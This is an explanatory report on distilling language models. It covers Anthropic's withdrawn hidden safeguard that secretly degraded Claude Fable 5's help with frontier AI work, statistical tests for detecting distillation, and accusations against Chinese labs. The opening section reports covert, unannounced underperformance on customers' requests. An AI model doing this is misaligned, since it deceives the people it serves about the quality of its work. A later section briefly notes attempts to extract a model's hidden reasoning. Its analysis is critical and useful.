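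This objection became a public controversy in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The original system card, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, announced a hidden safeguard against "requests targeting frontier LLM development". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's three examples: building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up AI development, and added that its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

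The hidden safeguard applied to frontier development, not to distillation. Fable 5 would keep answering requests for such work, but less effectively and without notifying the customer. The original wording, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, contrasted this with Anthropic's measures against distillation attempts and against dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Customers could see when those measures took effect. *Behold Mythos!* lists the hidden safeguard's methods: changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which shift the signals inside the network to influence its behaviour.

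Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within 48 hours, after widespread criticism. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, which therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard could also cover a narrower set of requests, with very few false alarms, letting Anthropic release the model sooner.

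Under the revised policy, customers can see when a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the API gives a reason for the refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the change among its revisions for 11 June. The restriction on frontier development remains. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy and argued that Anthropic should drop these refusals. thezvi considered the secrecy a serious mistake but accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models.

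## Tests for whether one model was trained on another

When a chatbot gives a rival product's name as its own, that is weak evidence that its developer distilled the rival, because training on recent web text alone can produce the same answer. A model has no record of who built it, so when someone asks, it continues the conversation with likely words. People have posted a great many ChatGPT conversations online since 2022, which makes "ChatGPT" a likely ending for a chatbot's sentence that begins "I am". Fine-tuning on examples with the right name usually corrects the answer, but the old one may return in situations those examples didn't cover, such as a conversation in another language.

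If 30% of distilled models and 20% of other models sometimes gave a rival's name as their own, an investigator who first put the probability of distillation at 50% would raise it to only 60% after seeing a wrong name. A correct name doesn't clear a model either, because a distiller can easily delete the teacher's name from the collected answers.

### Watermarks that reach the student

A provider can prepare better evidence by putting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into its model's text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method. Before the model writes each token, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and slightly raises the logits of the tokens in it. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the green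 tokens and find more than chance would produce.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the green tokens that the watermark favors. They call such text radioactive because it contaminates the models that learn from it.

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green at every step and a suspected student generates 10,000 tokens. If it never learned from marked text, about 2,500 of them should be green, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 43. The provider counts 2,700, which is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected count. The p-value, the probability that a model that never learned from marked text would produce a count at least this high, is about two in a million. The same share of green tokens in a sample of 1,000 would give a p-value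 of about 8%, so a faint preference takes a lot of text to detect.

In practice, the test is harder because the green list changes with the preceding tokens. The student shows the inherited preference only after sequences that occurred in its training data, which are rare in most of its writing. Sander and colleagues therefore tested the student on text like the teacher's. They had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions and answers, with and without a watermark, and trained another on mixtures of the marked and unmarked text. The table gives the share of marked training data and the resulting p-value.

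| What the provider has to test with | Student's weights are available | Student returns only text |
|---|---|---|
| The marked text the student trained on | 1% marked: below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked: below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Similar marked text | 5% marked: below 10⁻⁵ | 10% marked: below 10⁻⁵ |

The bottom row is more realistic because a provider can't be sure which answers a distiller collected through many accounts. The text-only test took roughly 10,000 queries to the student.

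These p-values are reliable only if the test skips phrases that the model repeats from its prompt. The test prompts contain the watermark, so a model that repeats them will write too many green tokens even if it never trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues counted those repeats in the text-only test, models that had not trained on marked text got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. Skipping the repeats raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from a valid test.

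Further training weakens the mark. When 10% of a student's training data was marked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written conversations raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained to write watermarked text can lose the ability when fine-tuned on normal text. A commercial student may go through much more training than the models in either experiment did.

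### Marking reasoning traces

Mathematical working is harder to mark than conversation, because forcing in an unlikely green token can spoil a calculation. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling to this problem. The provider again uses a proxy student, but now looks for tokens that will teach a student to prefer green ones. Each candidate token y gets the score

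Δ(y) = q(y) · (g(y) − L),

where q(y) is the proxy's probability for y, g(y) is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise, and L is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. The teacher's software adds a multiple of this score to the token's logit.

Suppose the proxy gives "so" 60%, "thus" 30% and "palest" 10%, and "so" and "palest" are green. L is then 0.7, and the scores are 0.18 for "so", −0.21 for "thus" and 0.03 for "palest". An ordinary watermark would boost "so" and "palest" equally. The fingerprint boosts "so" six times as much as "palest", which does less harm to the text and favours a word the student is likely to use.

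On school mathematics problems, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09. The fingerprint also did better when the student belonged to a different model family from the proxy. But a provider that used a threshold of 0.01 to test 100 models not trained on its outputs would expect to flag one wrongly. More test text can lower the p-value, which Xu and colleagues calculate with the cautious formula p = exp(−2n(s − γ)²), where n is the number of positions tested, s is the student's green share and γ is the expected share. If γ is 50% and s is 51%, then 10,000 positions give a p-value of 0.14 and 100,000 give two in a billion.

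Providers would probably mark only suspicious traffic, since a strong fingerprint lowers the quality of the answers. In one experiment, the teacher model solved only 52% of the problems when its answers were marked. With selective marking, a student's training data would mix marked and unmarked answers, and the fingerprint faded as the marked share fell.

Liu and colleagues, whose distillers collected only 1,000 answers each, got much weaker results with both methods. The fingerprint left almost no signal in any student. The table gives the p-values for the ordinary watermark.

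| How the student learned | Unmarked answers | Marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training on answers | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Also trained to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Direct training on answers to generated questions | 0.00000003 | 0.00000003 |

In the last row, the test implicates the student trained on unmarked answers as strongly as the other student, which would seriously weaken the test as evidence in court. Liu and colleagues don't explain this result. A provider that relied on the formula without testing a student trained on unmarked answers would have missed the problem.

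One likely reason for the missing signals is the small number of answers. Another is that the green list depended on the four preceding tokens, compared with two in the main experiments by Sander and colleagues. They had found that the inherited mark weakens as the number of preceding tokens grows. Their typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four.

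Liu and colleagues also rewrote the watermarked answers before training. Paraphrasing raised the watermark's p-value from 0.31 to 0.53, and translating the answers into French and back raised it to 0.80. Since 0.31 was already no evidence of a watermark, we can infer little from these results about whether a strong mark would survive. Rewriting also lowered the student's average accuracy, from 58% to 56% after paraphrasing and to 49% after translation. Liu and colleagues cite but did not test ReasMark, another 2026 watermark, which its developers designed to survive the distillation of reasoning.

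### Tracing a teacher without a watermark

A provider that sold answers without a hidden mark has to look for natural similarities between its model's text and the suspected student's. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on text from five open models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing the students' words with the teachers' was barely better than guessing, but comparing grammar worked better. They labelled each word with its part of speech, found the 50 most common four-word patterns, such as article–adjective–noun–preposition, and trained a classifier on them. Its accuracy was between about 50% and 70%, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The classifier always picks one of the five models, even if the student was trained on none of them.

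Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They give both versions text from each candidate teacher and measure how well each predicts it. Each teacher's score is the older version's average loss on that teacher's text minus the student's. The example below uses invented losses to show why the older version matters.

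| Source of the text | Older version's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Most of what the student has learned since its older version resembles teacher A. The student predicts teacher B's text best, but the older version did too, because B writes simple text. The investigator has to see the probability that the student assigns to text the investigator supplies, so in practice the test requires published weights or an unusually open API.

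The test identified the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves, and the signal appeared after as few as 32 training examples. Naming the best match is easier than deciding whether the true teacher is among the candidates. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a margin, which they set using other students. They measured false positives by removing the true teacher from the candidates and checking whether the test still named a teacher.

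| Students | Candidate teachers | Right teacher ranked first | Right teacher formally accused | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the researchers, margin set with the same teachers | 4 | 19 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Trained by the researchers, margin set with other teachers | 4 | 19 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Released students of DeepSeek's R1 | 10 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

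Even with no false accusations in 19 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 15%. The second row is closer to what a provider would face when investigating a teacher that nobody has studied before. If the provider tested 100 models, ten of them trained on its own model, the rates in that row would give about seven correct accusations and 24 false ones. The false-accusation trials used only distilled models with the true teacher left out, so they don't measure how often the test flags a model that had no teacher.

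Two changes made the test much less reliable. When the distiller had told the teacher to answer in an unusual format, the test identified the teacher for only two of four students. When the researchers had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning traces, the test identified the teacher for none of the seven released students. An outsider investigating a commercial model that hides its traces would face the same problem. The provider can read its own traces, but it might still find it harder to detect a student that learned only from answers or summaries.

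Once investigators know the teacher, they can also investigate which parts of a student's output came from it. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) runs each response back through the teacher, the student, and the student as it was before distillation. If the teacher assigns a step in the response a much higher probability than the original student does, that step probably came from distillation.

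Fingerprinting tests compare how models respond to a fixed set of questions. Liu and colleagues tried one called DuFFin, with 508 multiple-choice questions, on their Qwen teacher and three students. The students gave the same answer as the teacher to 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions. An unrelated Mistral model matched the teacher on 36%, and a small Qwen model that had not trained on the collected answers matched it on 71%. Choosing the closest match would therefore have picked out the small Qwen model, a relative of the teacher, instead of any of the three students.

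### Resemblance without copying

Rawat and colleagues also applied their test to models whose training is secret. It ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model released two months after R1, and ranked OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model among the most likely teachers of R1. R1 also favored the unusual characters that o1 tends to write. The paper calls all these findings preliminary, and one of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

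The same test ranked R1 and the earlier QwQ model highest as possible teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. This is weak evidence that OpenAI distilled either one, because the researchers had no suitable older version of GPT-OSS and used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, instead. They also suggest that R1 and QwQ may resemble GPT-OSS because all three learned from o1, directly or through one another. Since OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces, the test would tend to rank o1 too low and put a model that may have learned from o1 in its place.

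A watermark avoids confusion between similar teachers, but it can't show how the marked text reached the student. The developer may have bought the text through false accounts, scraped it from a public website, or hired people who secretly used a chatbot for their work. The developer may also have trained, with permission, on another student's outputs. If one model writes the answers and a second rewrites them, Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their test would identify as the teacher.

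An accuser can also cheat by choosing the watermark key after seeing the suspect's text. Among a million random keys, about one will give an innocent model a p-value of one in a million, so trying enough keys can make any model look guilty. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that someone could imitate a company's watermark to damage its reputation. Watermarked text planted on the web might also end up in an honest developer's training data. Liu and colleagues cite research on both dangers: *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024), by Jian Liu and others, and DITTO (2026), which forges watermarks by distillation.

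### What an accusation would need

The accuser should fix the test, the key and the threshold before examining the suspect, and leave a sealed copy with a neutral party. An independent laboratory should then run the test on the suspect and on models known to be innocent, including relatives of the teacher, students of other teachers, and models trained on recent web text without deliberate distillation. If the test also flags these controls, even a very small p-value for the suspect is not evidence of copying.

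The significance threshold has to account for every pairing of a model with a candidate teacher. A provider that checks 50 models against ten teachers makes 500 comparisons, so it must require a p-value below 0.0001 for each to keep the chance of any false accusation under 5%. The test is much stronger if the suspect model's developer has published its weights and an earlier version, but a company with something to hide is unlikely to publish either.

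Even a sound result would show only that the student learned from the teacher's text. To show that the developer broke the provider's terms by collecting that text, the accuser also needs evidence from outside the model, such as account and network records.

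## Company and government reports of unauthorised distillation

Providers have account and network records for the requests they answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used such records to report campaigns of unauthorised distillation, and the US government has made similar accusations. All the companies they have named are Chinese.

To fully support an accusation of unauthorised distillation, the accuser has to show that someone collected a model's outputs in breach of the provider's terms, that a particular company was responsible, and that this company trained a model on those outputs. The provider can see the requests, but it has to infer who was behind the accounts, and it normally can't inspect the machines used for training.

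### OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, also spoke out that January. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell how much data was involved or whether any of it was used to train R1.

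DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1 along with the reviewers' questions. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately used synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining the base model. However, some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Nature that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other groups' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's method didn't need OpenAI's data. The denial covers only OpenAI's models and the R1 described in the paper, not later versions or the models of Anthropic and Google.

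OpenAI renewed the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees and had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. The memo, as quoted by Just Security, said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and collect their outputs. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies were using unauthorised resellers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces and now combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

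Code that collects answers automatically is good evidence that DeepSeek gathered data in an organised way, if OpenAI has correctly identified who wrote it. But companies also collect rivals' answers to test their own models, and the code alone wouldn't show whether DeepSeek intended to use the answers for testing or training.

### Google and Anthropic in February 2026

Google published a report on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describing a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Google inferred this aim from the prompts and didn't name the organisation behind them. The campaign was small compared with those Anthropic later reported, but larger than the whole pool of answers collected for s1.

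On 23 February, Anthropic accused three companies of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Company-specific evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
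| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions but didn't publish the metadata, addresses or account names. The one prompt it published approximated those it had seen.

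Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This doesn't prove distillation, because a reseller's ordinary customers might also switch quickly to a new model. The match between the traffic and MiniMax's product plans is harder to explain by resale, but outsiders can't check how close it was.

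### The White House and Kimi K3

The US government took up the accusation in a memo to federal agencies on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused actors based mainly in China of using proxy accounts and manipulated prompts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

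Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He didn't describe the information in the post. The same day, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Researchers interviewed for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) noted the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

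Moonshot denied that it had created K3 by distillation. This denial doesn't settle whether the company used any of Claude's answers in training, since a developer can add a small amount of distilled data to a model trained mostly in other ways.

China's Commerce Ministry also replied, in a statement that AFP covered on 27 July in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). A full translation appears in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry made four main points:

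- The accusations had no evidence or legal basis and served as a pretext for sanctions.
- Chinese models had appeared so soon after the American ones, and some were so advanced, that distillation couldn't explain them.
- Many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, so the United States was applying a double standard.
- Nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off their access to open Chinese models.

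The timing limits how Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to train K3, but does not rule out that it did. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, about five weeks before K3, which is very little time to collect its answers and pretrain a huge model on them. But fine-tuning can happen at the end of development and, as s1 showed, can take far less time.

The ministry named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model. Thinking Machines Lab openly distilled one, Kimi K2.5, but the model is open, so the company didn't need false accounts to access it.

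Chinese officials were less dismissive in private, according to an American official cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments.

### Anthropic's second report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means the full three months.

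| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests per day in the period Anthropic chose. Anthropic doesn't explain why it used different periods. The Alibaba figure may overlap with an earlier claim, reported by CyberScoop, that Alibaba had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice.

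According to Anthropic, Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to its requests, then turned the results into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Zhipu used Claude to grade answers, write tasks and clean reasoning traces that Zhipu had already collected. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. Through these requests, customers of both companies unknowingly gave an American company private information, including passwords from Chinese companies and, in DeepSeek's case,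 access details for a Russian government database.

This report gives little support to the White House's claim about K3. Anthropic writes that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older line of models. It mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, but the only attempt to distil Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up because of Fable's safeguards.

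### The joint advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed government accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns.

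The advisory lists the American models each company used and the skills it wanted to copy. According to the advisory, StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of Step 4. CyberInsider reports that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. The agencies list many models for DeepSeek and Moonshot but don't describe the evidence linking the traffic to the companies.

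Some of the dates in the DeepSeek entry can't be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 less than a month later, before at least eight of the 12 existed. But DeepSeek kept updating both models under similar names, so the table compares the sources with the later versions.

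| Source in the advisory | Public release | Next DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
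| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

(The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the names of any OpenAI products. The agencies may have meant versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.)

If "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list. But the list would still conflict with the agencies' dates. DeepSeek can't have finished distilling Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because they came out in August and September. Either the campaign lasted longer than the advisory says or the list includes models from a later campaign.

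The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out. The agencies may again have used one name for a model and its successors. The list for Moonshot has 18 entries, but two of them, "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image", are the same model. Another entry is GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use them, so distilling it would not normally be unauthorised.

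These mistakes make it harder to rely on the agencies' broader conclusions, though they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen. One such conclusion is that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. The $5.6 million is for the training run of the original V3, and DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Of the models on the list, only the GPT-4 family existed in time to contribute to that run, so the others could not have affected its cost.

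The agencies also infer from the size of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. A large number of requests shows that a company considers the answers useful, but it doesn't show how much of the company's progress came from them.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. An embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies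 had responded to requests for comment.

### OpenAI's report on Moonshot

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed the same pattern, and OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. The users tried to make a model reveal encrypted reasoning from another conversation. OpenAI wrote that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

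OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but didn't know whether the other users belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide more information "for security reasons". The company also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

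Reports differ on how the number of suspicious users rose to 15,000. Johnson writes that it had climbed to that figure by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* says that OpenAI found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts after investigating further. If Business Today is right, much of the increase could come from a wider search rather than from new users.

Outside researchers had independently found the same weakness and tested it in early July, so some of the traffic may have come from people with no connection to Moonshot. Business Today suggests that the campaign may have helped to train Kimi K3. The low-level activity at the start of the month might have done so, but the spike of 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July came eight days after Moonshot released K3 and could only have been useful for a later model.

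### Resellers and purchased conversations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese users and companies reach it through proxy services, often called transfer stations, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. An account in such a network may therefore carry requests from several unrelated organisations.

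Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When accounts are shared, the number of requests attributed to each company can depend on how the provider counts. Suppose a network sends a million requests in a day, of which 600,000 contain company A's standard instruction, 100,000 come from company B, and the rest come from ordinary customers. A provider that counts by instruction would attribute 600,000 requests to company A, but one that counts everything from the accounts company A used might attribute the whole million. Anthropic doesn't explain which counting rule it used for its totals.

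A company can also obtain a model's answers without sending it requests. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other services. The provider's records would then lead to the vendor or its customers rather than to the company that trained on the answers.

Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect training data. That is plausible, but a company might also sell only American models because customers in China can't buy them directly. Evidence that MiniMax saved the conversations and trained on them would be more convincing than the choice of products.

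The Next Web points out that mistaken suspicion can also harm ordinary customers, because the advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

### From requests to training data

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much data a company trained on. If a developer's own model writes eight answers to each of 100,000 problems and Claude grades them all, the provider will record 800,000 exchanges, but none of the answers in the training set will be Claude's. Most of the requests Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning traces Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and programming. A company that buys 100,000 transcripts, however, may train on all of them without appearing in the provider's records.

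Requests sometimes show that a company trained a model on the outputs. Anthropic could see SenseTime using Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, which is much stronger evidence than a large number of exchanges. Anthropic may have had similar evidence for naming three versions of Qwen, but it hasn't published any. It also says that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

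Providers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing account records could reveal how they detect distillers, and the forwarded conversations contain other people's private data. An independent auditor could examine the records without making them public, but none of these reports mentions such a review.

The accusers also benefit if people believe them. The American companies compete with the Chinese ones, whose open models are free or cheap. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on chips, and the US government was considering sanctions when Kratsios accused Moonshot. Computer Weekly notes that the American companies face lawsuits over their own training data and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their use of other people's work differed from what they accused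 the Chinese companies of doing, and got no reply before publication. The Chinese companies and government have just as strong an interest in denying the accusations, and they haven't published training records that would support their denials.

The accusers share information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. Anthropic sends technical indicators to other developers and the authorities, and OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign through government channels. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary critical of the accusations, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also coordinate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If the agencies relied on Anthropic's account data, their advisory and Anthropic's reports would partly describe the same observations.

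The Chinese papers and patents that Reuters reviewed are independent of the accusers' records and make a blanket denial hard to believe, but they can't confirm that Alibaba sent 151 million requests to Claude or that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable.

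## How much distillation explains rival models' progress

Even if the accusations are accurate, they don't show how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But in the same report, which The Straits Times carried, two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

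In February Anthropic took a similar position to the official's, writing that the companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic couldn't say exactly how large the gains were, but its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called them "meaningful" and "substantial". Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models.

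Some independent analysts give distillation less weight. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" Chinese progress and that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor even in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

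Some of these claims are compatible, since distillation can be essential to progress without being its main cause. Settling the rest would require knowing how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation, but only their present lag can be measured. If they trail by four months now and would otherwise trail by ten, distillation has saved them six months. If they would otherwise trail by five, it has saved them one.

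### The lag of open models

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to the research group Epoch AI. It measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. These figures cover open-weight models from every country, but Chinese companies have released most of the strongest ones.

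The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by November 2025, five months earlier. The lag doesn't measure how long the open model will take to reach today's best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another index and puts Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at 51 points in June, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 by June.

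Distillation would produce a lag of a few months, because a copier has to wait for the teacher's release, collect answers, train on them and test the result. But a company could also follow a few months behind without ever querying a rival's model, by reading published research and seeing from rivals' products which approaches work. Chan points to Chinese designs that reduce the computing resources the attention mechanism needs, including one that DeepSeek developed and Zhipu adopted. A teacher's answers wouldn't have supplied these designs. Lambert thinks the gap is somewhat larger than it looks, because of how the Chinese companies approach benchmarks.

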